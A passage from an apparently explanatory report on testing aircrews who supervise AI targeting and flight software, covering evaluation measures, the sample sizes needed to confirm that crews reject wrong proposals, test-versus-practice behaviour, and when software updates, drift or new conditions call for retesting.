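| The crew's estimate of that accuracy | It uses the same units as the true figure, unlike a seven-point scale | Within 10 percentage points in each set of conditions |
| Every proposal, whether it was correct, and the crew's decision | It fills in the two-by-two table | Rejects 90 percent of wrong proposals and accepts 80 percent of correct ones |
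| What evidence the crew opened, and how long it took | It can expose a lucky guess | Looks at the image before every approval |
| Targets and ground that the system missed | The two-by-two table leaves them out | Asks about at least three of four skipped areas |
| Every handover and override, who started it, and whether it was needed | A simple count mixes good takeovers with bad ones | Takes over whenever the jet is about to break a safety limit |
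| Workload and performance on other tasks | A crew may check well only when it has nothing else to do | Meets the other marks at normal mission workload |

An evaluator should also keep separate records for each aircraft. Dolan reported that fighter pilots in a simulator mostly kept trusting three sound jets when the fourth was faulty. An average over all four jets would hide whether the pilots had told the faulty one from the others.

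The strength of a test's evidence depends on how many wrong proposals the crew sees. To show with 95 percent confidence that a crew rejects at least 90 percent of wrong proposals, the evaluator must present 29 of them and see the crew reject them all. Collecting 29 takes about 145 proposals if the software is 80 percent accurate and about 1,450 if it is 98 percent accurate. In the second case, the evaluator would have to plant errors and then, as after staged failures in training, tell the crew the software's real error rate.

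Good crews can also fail this standard. A crew that rejects 95 percent of wrong proposals on average has only about a 23 percent chance of rejecting 29 in a row. A squadron could use a longer test that allows a few mistakes, or accept less certainty about each crew and pool the results to judge its training as a whole.

People may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Tate describes earlier mammography software that helped doctors find cancers in experiments but didn't improve detection rates in ordinary practice. Some researchers think this is because doctors behaved differently during the studies. Evaluators can look for the same effect by comparing how a crew performs in tests and on routine training flights. An article on the national security site War on the Rocks suggests monitoring operators as well as the AI, as carmakers do with cameras that check whether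 drivers are paying attention.

### When to test again

A clearance applies to a particular version of the software, in the conditions tested, with the crew as it was that day. The think tank CNAS (2024) recommends treating the testing of military AI as a continual process that includes real-world conditions and unusual cases. Several events should trigger a new assessment:

- A software update that could change what the system proposes or how it flies.
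- New conditions, such as a different climate, an unfamiliar type of vehicle or a new enemy decoy.
- A change in the crew's authority, above all from approving attacks to vetoing them.
- A gradual fall in accuracy without any update. Razin and Alexander call this drift, and it happens as the world moves away from the data used to train the software.
- A lapse by the crew, such as approving a target that the displayed evidence contradicted, or a long break from flying with the jet.

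A full test after every update would be impractical if updates arrived overnight. Evaluators could instead run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases. If the two versions labeled only ten of 500 recorded vehicles differently, and all ten had cold engines, the crew could practice on vehicles with cold engines and keep the rest of its clearance. If the new version changed 100 labels with no obvious pattern, the crew would have to retake the whole test. This comparison can't show how the new version will handle a kind of vehicle missing from the recordings.

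Crews need retesting after a system improves as well as after it develops a fault. Suppose a crew has learned to refuse the targets a system proposes through smoke, because only 14 of every 40 were right. An update raises that to 38 of 40. Unless someone tells the crew about the change and lets them practice with the new version, the crew will probably go on refusing, and will miss 38 real targets for every two wrong ones they avoid.
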